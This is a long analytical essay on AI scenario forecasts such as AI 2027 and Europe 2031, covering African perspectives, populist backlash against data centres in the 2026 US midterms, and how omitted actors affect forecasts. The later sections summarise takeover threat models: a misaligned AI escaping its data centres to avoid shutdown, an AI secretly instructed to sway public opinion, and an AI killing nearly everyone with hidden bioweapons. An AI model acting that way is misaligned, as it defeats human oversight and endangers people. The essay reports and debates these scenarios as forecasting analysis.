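|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable World | Over $17 trillion | – | $231 trillion | – |
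| Growth World | About $13.5 trillion | 21% | Roughly the same | Close to 0% |
| Divided World | $10.8 trillion | 36% | $186 trillion | 19% |
| World@War | $9.6 trillion | 44% | $152 trillion | 34% |

In every case, Africa loses a larger share of its economy than the world as a whole does. The most striking case is the Growth World, where a deal between the two superpowers leaves the world about as rich as in the Sustainable World but Africa's economy a fifth smaller. The Institute concludes that African countries should integrate their markets and act together, whichever future comes. That conclusion is partly built into the scenarios, because the Sustainable World assumes African integration, better government and fewer wars as well as a friendlier world. The gap between it and the other worlds therefore doesn't measure the effect of global politics alone.

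Africa's governments clearly reach the fourth step of the scale only in the Sustainable World, where they decide to integrate. Even there, the modellers make that decision for them. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot model what leaders intend or how skilfully they use their position.

AI is not one of the two things the Institute for Security Studies' programme varied across its scenarios. Among the Institute's measures of power, the closest to AI is investment in information and communication technology. In its 2026 reassessment, *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, the programme accepts that it underestimated how fast AI would advance. It now expects AI and cyberattacks to take over the fighting in its World@War scenario, and admits that this scenario does not adequately cover AI systems outside human control. The reassessment relies on a forecast of self-improving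 AI in 2027 that appears to be the American scenario *AI 2027*, so that scenario is already influencing African ones.

The Institute draws a more hopeful conclusion from the rivalry than Kokotajlo and his co-authors do. It puts China about seven months behind the United States, calls this parity, and argues that it helps because both powers must agree to any global rules. It cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, since a country has used them only when no other country had them, and treaties on them followed once the Soviet Union had caught up.

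The nuclear comparison doesn't quite support this. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Each side seems to have been deterred by the other's ability to strike back, which doesn't require equal strength. A country seven months behind in AI might not have that ability if takeoff were fast. In *AI 2027*, the main argument against slowing down is that a Chinese competitor is close behind. Parity could make both governments willing to negotiate or afraid to pause.

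The Institute also wants to end the release of powerful open-weight models because it fears terrorists would adapt them. It gives OpenAI as its example of a company pursuing open systems, although OpenAI keeps its leading models closed. The security argument still deserves an answer, but a ban would hurt Africans. Ireri and colleagues recommend compressed open-weight models as a cheap way for African researchers to run safety tests. Without open models, these researchers would need grants or permission from the companies whose products they want to check.

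### Four African stories about AI

The scenarios in *The future of AI in Africa* (Karuri-Sebina, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) are about AI from the start, unlike the Institute's worlds. Professor Geci Karuri-Sebina led the project for the School of International Futures, a British organisation, with Canadian and Swedish public funding. Four young African researchers from different parts of the continent, Iman Bashir, Fisayo Oyewale, Shem Omasire and Gideon Olanrewaju, reviewed trends in areas such as energy, education and identity. Members of 15 organisations in an African AI development programme then joined online workshops in the second half of 2022 and a meeting in Dakar.

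The team did not vary fixed conditions as the Institute did. It wrote four narratives, which look about 25 years ahead and differ mainly in who controls technology and for what purpose:

- *Another Green World*: rural cooperatives run technology centres, and villages with long experience of crises become leaders in innovation.
- *Centre of the Pendulum*: in 2050, supporters of Ubuntu, an African philosophy of community, want technology to serve shared ends. Their opponents want individuals to decide for themselves what being African means. Technology companies exploit the quarrel to sell their products.
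- *Playing the Power Tune*: a group of citizens and members of the elite designs a game through which people learn about data and help to make decisions about it.
- *From Africa, With Africa and for Africa*: local experts build AI on African knowledge and traditions and sell it abroad.

Unlike in *AI 2027*, Africans make nearly all the decisions in these four stories, and the United States and China have no role in the summaries. In *Centre of the Pendulum*, Africans also disagree about the aims, which puts them on the fifth step. Without the two countries, the stories cover dependence on chip suppliers less well than the American scenarios do. African experts would need chips from somebody to export AI in 2050, and the supplier may set conditions.

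Karuri-Sebina and colleagues call their work normative, meaning that it describes what they want to happen. The participants agreed on a vision of a healthy and peaceful Africa with inclusive and responsible AI, then worked backwards to the steps needed to reach it. The recommendations include more electricity and internet access, technical training, and African control over African data. The report treats present AI as "narrow", or built for single tasks. That view was already becoming outdated when the report appeared in 2024, and most of the workshops probably took place before ChatGPT existed. A government therefore can't learn from the report how to prepare for superintelligence, but it can learn what one group of Africans wants AI to achieve. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, poverty ends in developing countries, but nobody asks the people there what else they want.

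### Future systems or present harm?

Writers on the Global South, including Africans, disagree about how much attention governments with little money should give to AI that doesn't yet exist. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that these governments should pay attention to it now. The paper defines highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people. In 2024, Abungu's team expected such systems within five to ten years. Cecil Abungu also helped lead the work on severe risks in Africa.

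Abungu and colleagues describe six dangers, most of which start from an existing weakness. Many poorer countries sell cheap labour, so they would lose income if rich countries used AI to bring call centres and factories home. Foreign governments already supply drones to African wars and could supply better weapons later. A dictator could use AI agents to watch opponents without worrying that the agents might refuse orders, as soldiers sometimes do. AI could also manipulate people more effectively, and could spread Western values and weaken local cultures. The last danger is misalignment, which could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone.

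Abungu and colleagues think governments must act before highly capable AI systems exist because national rules would come too late. People could get round a ban with a virtual private network, and the computers running the AI would often be in another country. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert groups on highly capable AI, and coalitions of states to pressure AI companies and Western governments.

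In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay written around 2021 for the AI Now Institute, Singh and Vale argue that talk of superintelligence distracts from harm that is already happening. They point to partly autonomous weapons in Libya, call-centre jobs in the Philippines, and the mining and electronic waste caused by AI. In their view, whether a threat is existential depends partly on how vulnerable and exposed a society is, so a shock that a rich country survives could destroy a poor community.

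The point about vulnerability is sound, and Ireri and colleagues later built their model on the same idea. But Singh and Vale also claim that present risks in the Global South match superintelligence in magnitude and moral significance, and their evidence doesn't show this. They cite a report that bots handled almost 25% of call-centre work in early 2021, up from less than 10% before the pandemic. This is serious for the workers, but it is far from a threat to a whole population's survival. Their description of dangerous AI as "far-off" is also less convincing now that the Institute for Security Studies thinks self-improving AI could arrive within a few years.

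The two sides' concerns overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. Both worry about job losses and autonomous weapons, and several remedies would address the concerns of both. For example, a team that can trace a deepfake during an election would also be useful in a crisis involving a far more capable system. But a foreign ministry with only one diplomat working on AI has to choose between assigning that person to a treaty on superintelligence and to rules for exporting electronic waste. The better choice depends mostly on how soon one expects superintelligence and whether a single diplomat from a small country could affect it.

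Segun and colleagues try to cover both immediate and remote risks. They propose an African AI safety institute, an annual forum under the African Union, public education about AI, policies that put the rights of vulnerable people first, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. They found that only 26.8% of the African states they examined had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. In August 2025, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. The University of Cape Town now has a research hub on AI safety, where several of Ireri's co-authors work.

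### Starting a catastrophe and suffering one

Even if all of this is true, leaving Africa out of a scenario is largely justified when the aim is to forecast whether a catastrophe begins. African countries train no frontier models, and their decisions seem unlikely to change what OpenBrain or DeepCent does.

African states have some leverage, but little of it affects AI companies directly. The Democratic Republic of Congo dominates world cobalt production and has imposed quotas on it. But most cobalt goes into batteries, so an embargo would hurt carmakers long before it slowed an AI company. African countries also have 54 votes at the United Nations and 1.5 billion consumers. The Institute for Security Studies notes that these give them bargaining power only if governments can coordinate or credibly withhold access, and outside powers still usually deal with them one at a time.

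The objection is weaker for disasters that begin outside a leading AI company. Somebody could use AI to design a pathogen in any country with lax oversight, and a strained health system might not notice the outbreak until it had spread abroad. African evaluators could also help prevent a disaster. If a model's safeguards fail in Amharic, researchers in Addis Ababa may find out before anyone in San Francisco, and the same fault could matter everywhere.

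Differences between countries strongly affect who suffers and who recovers in any disaster that people survive, though they hardly matter in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where AI kills nearly everyone. After a $200 billion loss, for example, Britain might borrow and rebuild while Kenya waited decades for an international rescue. The Institute's figures for World@War, which costs Africa a larger share than the world as a whole, are consistent with this. A scenario that omits Africa can therefore explain correctly how a disaster began but get the number of deaths and the length of the recovery badly wrong.

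Africa would not necessarily do worse in every disaster. If a cyberattack shut down cloud services and electronic payments, an African district with few internet connections might be disrupted less than London. But it would have less to fall back on if the same attack stopped imports of fuel or medicine.

### Differences within Africa

A scenario that treats Africa as one actor ignores the differences between African countries, which is a lesser form of the mistake of leaving Africa out. The Institute for Security Studies warns that Africa is "not a single country", and the African Union depends on its members to carry out its decisions. North Africa's average income per person, adjusted for prices, is 27% of the EU's, while sub-Saharan Africa's is 9%. Nigeria and Egypt have the most potential power of any African countries in all four of the Institute's scenarios, but Nigeria enters the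 global top 20 only in the Sustainable World scenario.

African governments can also be on opposite sides of the same crisis. Abungu and colleagues cite reports that Rwanda has sent troops to support M23 rebels in eastern Congo while China has supplied the Congolese government with weapons and drones. If both sides obtained AI-controlled drones, each government would be acting on its own behalf, not for Africa as a whole. Rwanda is also the country named in the Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme, so a scenario could show AI improving care in a Rwandan clinic while making the war across the border deadlier.

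## How could populist movements change the course of AI development?

Voters can force a government to change course, and in 2026 many American voters tried. They approved limits on data centres in dozens of towns, and candidates who attacked the industry won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The best-known scenarios also include angry voters, but their anger has little effect on how the scenarios end.

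### What makes a movement populist?

In the most widely used definition, published in 2004, the Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde describes populism as a "thin-centred" ideology that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and demands that politics follow the people's general will. "Thin-centred" means these ideas don't amount to a full programme, so populists add others, such as socialism or nationalism. One populist can therefore accuse AI companies of stealing jobs while another accuses regulators of holding the country back.

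In 2001 Kurt Weyland, who studies Latin American politics, instead defined populism as a strategy in which a personal leader wins or keeps power through the direct support of a large and mostly unorganised following. Mudde's definition could cover residents of an Ohio town who petition against a data centre and blame corrupt politicians, but Weyland's wouldn't, because they have no such leader. Mudde's is more useful for AI scenarios, since much of the opposition to AI so far has been local and leaderless.

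Disliking AI isn't enough to make someone a populist on either definition. The Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports that Clayton Tucker, the newly elected agriculture commissioner of Texas, met ranchers everywhere who feared for their dwindling water. A better cooling system might settle that practical complaint. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026), Alex Roark, who runs a technology policy group, describes a complaint that is closer to populism and that better cooling wouldn't address. He thinks Americans resent the concentration of power in a few hands, and notes that many data centres arrived under non-disclosure agreements and without local consultation.

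### Four ways to change a scenario

A movement can block data centres, win office, frighten governing parties into regulating, or weaken international agreements.

Blocking data centres takes the least political power, because a town can do it. The effect on a scenario depends on how much capacity is lost and whether it is built elsewhere. Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030, according to an estimate in the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Suppose American compute would otherwise double every year, and Texas blocked its whole share with none of it moving to other states. After a year, the total would be 1.75 times the starting level instead of twice, and reaching twice that level would take almost three more months at the slower rate. The delay to AI progress would be shorter, perhaps six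 weeks, since Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that about half of past progress came from better algorithms. Even that would matter in *AI 2027*, where China is two months behind when the Oversight Committee votes. In practice, developers would move some projects to other states or to countries such as the Gulf monarchies, which would then have more leverage.

A movement that wins office has stronger tools. A governor can hold up permits. A president controls export rules, military contracts and emergency powers, which the President in *AI 2027* uses to take compute from OpenBrain's rivals. A populist president could use any of these powers against AI companies or to help them. Donald Trump, whom many political scientists class as a populist, has backed the industry. He said that communities that reject data centres are destined to become "backwards and poor", according to FOX 2 Detroit's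 *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

Movements can also change policy without winning elections, if governing parties fear losing votes. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley first opposed any moratorium on data centres. After his Republican opponent attacked him for it, Crowley backed a moratorium and an end to the industry's sales tax exemption, and he went on to win the governorship.

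International agreements are a natural target for populists because they take decisions away from the people populists claim to represent. Populists could easily attack the treaty in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which requires the United States to replace its chips and run an AI that a Chinese system helped to design. The scenario mentions no ratification vote, and the American public greets the deal with joy, but in reality 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but a populist successor could then try to cancel it. The Trump administration showed a mild form of this attitude in February 2025, when it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which about 60 countries supported. Britain's Labour government also declined, so refusing to sign isn't proof of populism.

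Populists can speed up AI development by approving data centres, repealing rules or rejecting a treaty that would slow it. Even a movement that opposes AI may give a government reasons to continue developing it. In the earlier draft of *Europe 2031*, the US government responds to protests in 2030 with job guarantees and cash payments funded by AI-driven growth, so stopping AI would also mean stopping the payments.

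### The backlash in *AI 2027*

Public anger in *AI 2027* begins with a protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. After the leak in October, 20% name AI as the country's most important problem, putting it at the top of Gallup's list for the first time. That is a large share for a question that people answer in their own words.

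No party, union or leader turns public anger about AI into a political programme. Some people want to shut AI down and others want to race faster. Activists talk about basic income and open source. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, but Congress only issues subpoenas and, in the slowdown ending, pays some money to displaced workers.

Public anger does have some effect. Worries about job losses are one reason the White House sets up the Oversight Committee, and public pressure contributes to the slowdown vote. But the anger, like the October summits, comes before both endings. At least two members must vote differently between the endings, and readers never learn who they are or why the public moved them in only one.

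AI 2027 mentions populists by name once, in February 2028 of the slowdown ending, when they demand stricter controls "across the spectrum". That same month, the President chooses a strategy of beating China outright. In the primaries that follow, every candidate promises to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders and offers some combination of winning the race and staying safe. The Vice President is trailing badly in March but wins easily in November, helped by the treaty with China. The superhuman AI that OpenBrain releases in May, with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI, may also have helped him. In the race ending, most Americans support negotiations with China in November 2027, but the President refuses. That ending doesn't describe the 2028 election.

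On the five-step scale, these populists only react, which is fairly plausible with a takeoff this fast. The leak and the committee's decision both come in October 2027, and nobody can build a party in a month. To affect the vote, a movement would have to be organised already, with members in Congress and perhaps a friendly governor in a state where OpenBrain has its data centres. In the scenario, the protesters have a year after the Washington march but don't build such a movement.

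### Populists in *Europe 2031*

Populists are better organised in the draft of *Europe 2031*. In the 2028 American primaries, candidates on the left and right call for data-centre moratoriums, protections for workers and bans on AI in schools. Candidates closer to the centre reach the general election with help from the industry, and the new president is as determined to beat China as the last one was. By then, attackers have set fire to a data centre and tried to kill several technology executives.

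In Juijn and colleagues' scenario, a party with the slogan "Stop the machines, save German jobs" is polling first in Germany, but they don't say whether it wins. In March 2031 the German chancellor argues for the American deal on ASML, so the party has presumably either lost the election or abandoned its main promise. Populist parties lead the polls in most EU countries by 2030, but the scenario doesn't show any of them carrying out an anti-AI policy in government.

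Populists matter more because other politicians fear them than because they hold office. That fear helps to explain why European leaders choose the weaker plan in 2026, long before any anti-AI party leads a poll. This kind of influence is realistic, but it can easily be left out of a scenario that only tracks who is in power.

Popular resistance in America also affects Germany indirectly. By 2030 local people oppose new industrial plants, and state politicians side with them. The leading American AI company wants to build robots quickly, so it buys existing factories, including those of Germany's largest carmaker. Berlin blocks the sale, the White House imposes very high tariffs on European cars, and Berlin gives in. This is the clearest case in either scenario of public anger changing the course of events, but it doesn't slow AI down. German workers and taxpayers bear much of the cost.

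### A slowdown through politics

*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* is a reply to *AI 2027* that keeps most of its technical assumptions but changes the politics. In it, superhuman AI doesn't arrive by the end of the decade. Its author doesn't think this is the most likely future and calls much of it horrific.

The two stories diverge in mid-2025, when a trade war grows into a depression. OpenBrain's shares collapse, a purchase of data centres falls through, and many smaller AI companies close. By early 2026 the United States has lost most of its supply of Taiwanese chips. Late that year China invades Taiwan, and TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep China from capturing it. New factories will take more than four years to build. With chips scarce and anti-AI feeling high, the American president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself. China puts all its resources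 into catching up and produces a model slightly better than its best human researcher, but by the end of 2027 progress in both countries has nearly stopped.

Opposition to AI plays a small part in this slowdown. It helps bring about the limit on OpenBrain's chips, but with TSMC's factory gone, neither country could have bought many more chips whatever voters wanted. The trade war contributes far more. Tariffs and isolationism are common in nationalist populism, and here they slow AI unintentionally.

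The outcome depends on technical assumptions as well as politics. The Chinese model speeds up research only threefold because its copies think too much alike, so thousands of them are worth about ten very fast colleagues. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is also better than any human researcher, but it speeds up research 50 times. OpenBrain's greater compute explains some of the difference, but if the Chinese model's copies had been as useful as Agent-4's, the chip shortage might not have prevented a takeoff.

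The economic part of this timeline has proved inaccurate. The real tariffs of 2025 did not cut America off from Taiwanese chips, and by the midterm elections of November 2026 there had been neither a depression nor an invasion. The Associated Press reports that data-centre construction was instead driving much of American growth. The post was more accurate about public opinion. In its scenario, hostility to AI rises sharply in late 2025, but almost nobody outside the technology industry considers AI their main concern.

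### What voters object to

Public opinion looks very different depending on whether people are asked about AI, a data center nearby or their vote. The Ohio figures below come from FOX 2 Detroit, and the exit-poll figures come from Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, spring 2025 | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | Median of 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% equally both |
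| Ohio Northern University, October 2026 | Ohio adults | Building data centres in their community | 55% oppose |
| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | American midterm voters | Building a new data centre in their community | 76% oppose |
| The same exit poll | American midterm voters | Importance of AI and data centres to their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |

The 76% is a poor measure of opposition to AI, because people can object to a data centre nearby without opposing AI, just as most would object to a nearby landfill site without wanting to end rubbish collection. But in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters say AI does more harm than good, and these voters tend to oppose a local data centre.

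The 23% does not show that the 20% in *AI 2027* has already come true, because the exit poll named the issue and asked how much it mattered. People are much more likely to call a named issue important than to raise it themselves in answer to an open question. AI and data centres came last of the five issues listed, while 90% of voters called government corruption crucial or major and 89% said the same of the cost of living. The Associated Press and CBS News give similar figures, but news organisations often share exit polls, so these may not be independent.

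Concern also varies widely between countries. In the Pew survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. A scenario that assumes people everywhere will become as concerned as Americans needs to explain why.

### Did AI move votes in the midterms?

Local referendums are the best evidence of voter opposition to data centres, because the measures dealt with nothing else. One count found 47 measures in 12 states, and restrictions had passed in 44 of the 45 with complete results. Another found 41 measures in ten states. Both include Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people and the only place where the industry won. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters supported a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, which rules out anything like a frontier training site.

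*The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) counts 265,967 votes across these small electorates, fewer than 6,000 per measure, with 77% in favour of restrictions. Many of the towns or their neighbours had seen a proposal for a data centre, so they aren't a representative sample of the country.

It is harder to show that data centres decided elections for higher office. Democrats campaigned against data centres and won Congress and at least five governorships from Republicans, but the party out of power usually gains in midterms, and voters were angrier about prices and corruption. The exit polls don't support one analyst's claim to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 favoured stronger regulation or restrictions, and some of them must have been Republicans. If many losing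 candidates also took this position, it can't explain much about who won.

Opposition to data centres is connected to anger about electricity bills. The Associated Press' *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) describes how Democrats ousted two Republicans from Georgia's utility commission in 2025, after household bills had risen six times in two years. Voters there who opposed data centres may mainly have wanted lower bills.

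The June 2026 Republican primary in Utah is more convincing evidence, because a swing between the parties can't explain the result. Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of the state senate, had championed an AI campus of up to 9 gigawatts near the Great Salt Lake. He lost to Stephanie Hollist, 43% to 34%, and two county commissioners who had backed the project also lost.

### Texas and the American right

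Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the "epicenter of AI development", but in August 2026 he announced a pause in approvals for new data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials shut down the automatic system responsible. Gina Hinojosa, who went on to defeat Abbott in the election, said the pause existed in name only and promised to halt approvals until the legislature passed protections.

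The pause shows that public anger can change a governing party's policy within months, though carrying out the new policy took longer. The pause probably sets AI companies back less than it seems to. Developers have asked to connect about 200 gigawatts of new demand to the Texas grid, more than twice its record peak, so most of those projects could not have gone ahead soon anyway.

Abbott's reversal exposed a split on the American right. Trump wants data centres and few rules, while most Republican voters don't want a data centre near them. In Lubbock, a Republican helped found a protest group. The split had already affected national policy in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Steve Bannon, who like Trump is one of the best-known populists on the right, had campaigned against the ban, as had Republican governors and child-safety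 groups. Trump responded in December with an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

The new Congress is unlikely to stop the construction of data centres. Slade and colleagues, who write for an outlet that campaigns against the industry, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who ran on a national moratorium. That is less than a tenth of the seats, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto by Trump. State rules are more likely, and Morgan Stanley's analysts expect them to divide the country into areas open to data centres and areas closed to them.

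Most of the proposals also have little to do with the dangers in *AI 2027*. Crowley is considering rules on water, electricity costs and local consent. A Senate bill would make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. OpenAI responded to the elections with a list of commitments to the communities where it builds. A company that met all these conditions could still train Agent-4 in its data centres.

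### Populists elsewhere

Populists outside the United States have given AI less attention, and those in government have often promoted it. In Germany's February 2025 election, the Alternative for Germany doubled its share of the vote to 20.8% after campaigning mainly against immigration. Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, which researchers often class as populist, leads a government that has regulated and funded AI. Its September 2025 AI law punishes harmful deepfakes with up to five years in prison and allows up to €1 billion of investment in AI and related technologies.

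Many scholars describe India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as combining populism with Hindu nationalism. In 2024 his government approved about $1.25 billion for a national AI programme that includes subsidised compute, and in February 2026 it hosted the global AI summit in Delhi. Modi sees AI as a source of national pride and development. An Indian movement against AI would have to start in opposition to Modi, the country's most successful populist.

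None of this rules out the rise of the German party in *Europe 2031*, but it takes the lead in the polls in November 2028, more than a year before the scenario's main wave of job losses in Europe. In America the backlash grew largely out of concerns about electricity bills and water, and Europe has fewer large data centres for people to vote against. Building many more quickly, as the French official in the draft recommends, might give such a party a similar issue to campaign on.

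## Does leaving countries and movements out make a scenario less realistic?

Leaving a country or movement out of a forecast does little harm if AI goes from human level to far beyond it within about a year and one developer is clearly ahead. If progress is slower, or several developers stay close together, a scenario about only two countries is likely to be wrong about more than the details. Critics and defenders of *AI 2027* disagree mainly about which of these situations is coming. Both sides also appeal to probability, and their arguments on that point are easier to reconcile than they seem.

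### The case for a small cast

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, because any future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did, the chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

People, including professional forecasters, often judge a more detailed story to be likelier. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports a test of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that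 the two superpowers would suspend relations, both in 1983. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, with average estimates of 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall with a sharp rise in oil prices.

An event is easier to believe when it comes with a reason, as when an invasion of Poland explains a break in diplomatic relations. Scenario writers can take advantage of this without meaning to. If "AI 2027" had included a cabinet crisis in Delhi and a disputed election in Nairobi, many readers would have called it more realistic, but the scenario as a whole would have been less likely to happen. Its authors would also have been guessing about politics they know less well than Washington's.

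The experiment also offers an argument for the other side. It can't show which group's estimate was more accurate, but if 0.47% was reasonable for the invasion and the suspension together, then the analysts who saw no mention of Poland rated the suspension much too low, probably because they hadn't considered that events in Poland could cause it.

### What an omission assumes

An author who leaves India out of a story that ends with a world government in 2030 still assumes that India does nothing before then that would prevent one. The same is true of every other missing actor. Each might have only a small chance of preventing a world government, but the chance that at least one of them would is higher.

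Suppose an author leaves out five actors, such as the EU, India, Japan, the Gulf monarchies and an American movement against AI, and each has a 5% chance of diverting events from the course the author describes. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the five act independently, the chance that at least one diverts events is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If each has a 20% chance, the total rises to about 67%, and the author should expect a diversion.

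Real actors are not independent. A leaked memo or a wave of job losses would prompt several of them to act at once, as the leak does in *AI 2027*, where European leaders, India and Israel all join the same summits. In the extreme case, where either all five divert events or none does, the chance of a diversion is only 5%, or 20% with the higher figure. If instead each actor moved only when the others didn't, the chances would add up to 25% or 100%, which is higher than under independence. Actors seem to move together more often than they avoid doing so, so 23% and 67% are probably too high for actors with these individual chances. But five governments acting together could change far more than one acting alone.

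This is consistent with the conjunction rule, under which adding to a story never makes it more likely. The probability of the shorter story already depends on what the missing actors do. In the ten-step story, each 80% should allow for the chance that India interferes. If the author reached those figures by thinking only about Washington and Beijing, the 11% is too high. Five independent actors, each with a 5% chance of derailing the story, would lower it to about 8%, and five with a 20% chance each would lower it to about 3.5%. An author can therefore leave India out of the text without making the scenario less accurate, as long as the estimate still accounts for what India might do.

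### Why the likeliest story is too calm

In a related criticism, the MIRI reviewer argues that *AI 2027* is "unrealistically smooth" because its authors worked forward one period at a time, choosing the most plausible next step each time. The reviewer compares this to planning a building project in which every stage looks manageable but the whole still finishes late. Real events over the same months might include a war over Taiwan, a large terrorist attack, extreme tariffs on chips or the exposure of a leading chief executive as a criminal.

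Lifland explained the problem to AXRP using an example in which something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens. *AI 2027* covers 33 months, from its publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027. If the months are independent, the chance that nothing extraordinary happens in any of them is about 37%, so an author who makes the best guess every month ends up with a story that is probably wrong about the period as a whole.

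The most likely single course of events can therefore differ considerably from a typical one. The MIRI reviewer thinks the most likely story has humans losing control of AI at the end of 2027, but puts the median date around 2030 or 2031, because shocks can delay AI by more than they can speed it up.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accept much of this. Lifland said they should perhaps have included more extraordinary events, though each one would have given critics a detail to attack as far-fetched. Kokotajlo has written that he expects real events to be messier, and that he and his co-authors were under pressure to keep the scenario simple and short. The reviewer concedes that a single story has no good solution to this problem, because any particular shock is unlikely. Planners who can write several stories have more room to include such shocks.

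Some of the likely surprises involve the countries that *AI 2027* leaves out. The reviewer expects an AI like Agent-4 to escape from its data centres as a precaution against being shut down. Countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia might host it as an "autonomous person" in return for help with their economies and international standing. In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee can shut Agent-4 down because it has never left OpenBrain's computers and no foreign government has offered to host it.

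### How much time the others have

The best defence of leaving out most countries and movements is that they would be too slow. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, makes this argument in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. In the scenario, the leading companies are one or two years ahead of the best open-source models, and takeoff also lasts a year or two. When the leaders' models pass human level, the models that everyone else can download are only somewhat better than those of 2025, so a country that relies on them has no way to restrain a superintelligence.

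Alexander makes the same point about politics. If things go this fast, there is no time for a grassroots campaign or a safety law, and the outcome depends on the companies' executives, alignment teams and any employees willing to make trouble.

A reviewer in Inference Magazine complains that *AI 2027* treats other nations as "background extras", and attributes this to a "Bay Area bubble view". According to the reviewer, the arms race in the story requires a small lead before takeoff to become an enormous one, and then to give one country a decisive advantage over all the others. The reviewer doubts that leads will grow so fast, because AI research has to wait for experiments, and experiments need chips. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its automated programmer but has only about 25 H100-equivalents per copy for experiments. *AI 2027* estimates that such programmers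 make AI research five times faster, while the reviewer estimates between 1.2 and 3 times.

Alexander replies that better researchers get more out of the same chips. He and his co-authors asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no extra compute, and most said somewhat faster. Alexander expects many such small gains to compound, so that takeoff takes about a year. This is weak evidence for such an important claim, but the reviewer's range is also a personal judgement.

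The *AI 2027* reviewer also expects companies to keep selling their best models, because they need the income to pay for research. Foreign governments would then know roughly what AI could do and have longer to respond than in the story, where they find out from a newspaper.

The range of timelines in *AI 2027* is wide enough that a cast of two countries could be about right or far too small. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming humans at everything during 2027. *AI 2027* notes that this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. At the fast end, it would take about ten weeks, and most governments would barely have time to respond. At the slow end, it would last until the end of 2031, after new elections in the United States, India and the EU.

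Even in a very fast takeoff, a state that could do something drastic within weeks would still matter. Alexander mentions a possible Chinese attack on American data centres, but Russia also has missiles and would have a similar reason to fear an American superintelligence.

### Buterin's objection

In the race ending, nobody can resist the leading AI. Ethereum cryptocurrency network co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that this result depends on a hidden assumption that the leader's powers become almost godlike while everyone else's economies and defences stay roughly where they were. He finds this hard to reconcile with the scenario's own account of technology. AI has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in 2030 nobody notices a dozen biological weapons spreading through the world's cities until the AI triggers them.

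Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold. Telling people at once that they are infected could cut it another threefold, and stronger immune defences another 1.5-fold. Together these give an 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would be just enough to stop even measles. These are rough guesses, and Buterin's own range for the total begins at tenfold, which would be too little to stop measles. He also argues that the defences needn't be perfect, because an AI that already has a powerful position would hesitate to risk it on an attack that might partly fail.

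The actors missing from the scenario would mostly be the ones installing and running these defences. Buterin sets three conditions for success. Local authorities must control their own physical security, the leading AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody prepares. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors and air filters in buildings.

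Kokotajlo replied in detail in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He agrees that a friendly rival with its own advanced AI could build such defences in time, but he doesn't expect one to exist. He imagines the leading companies spending 2028 absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors. China's AI wouldn't help, because it is misaligned too. An unhackable power grid wouldn't save France either, since France would still have to defeat an army of robots built in the United States and China.

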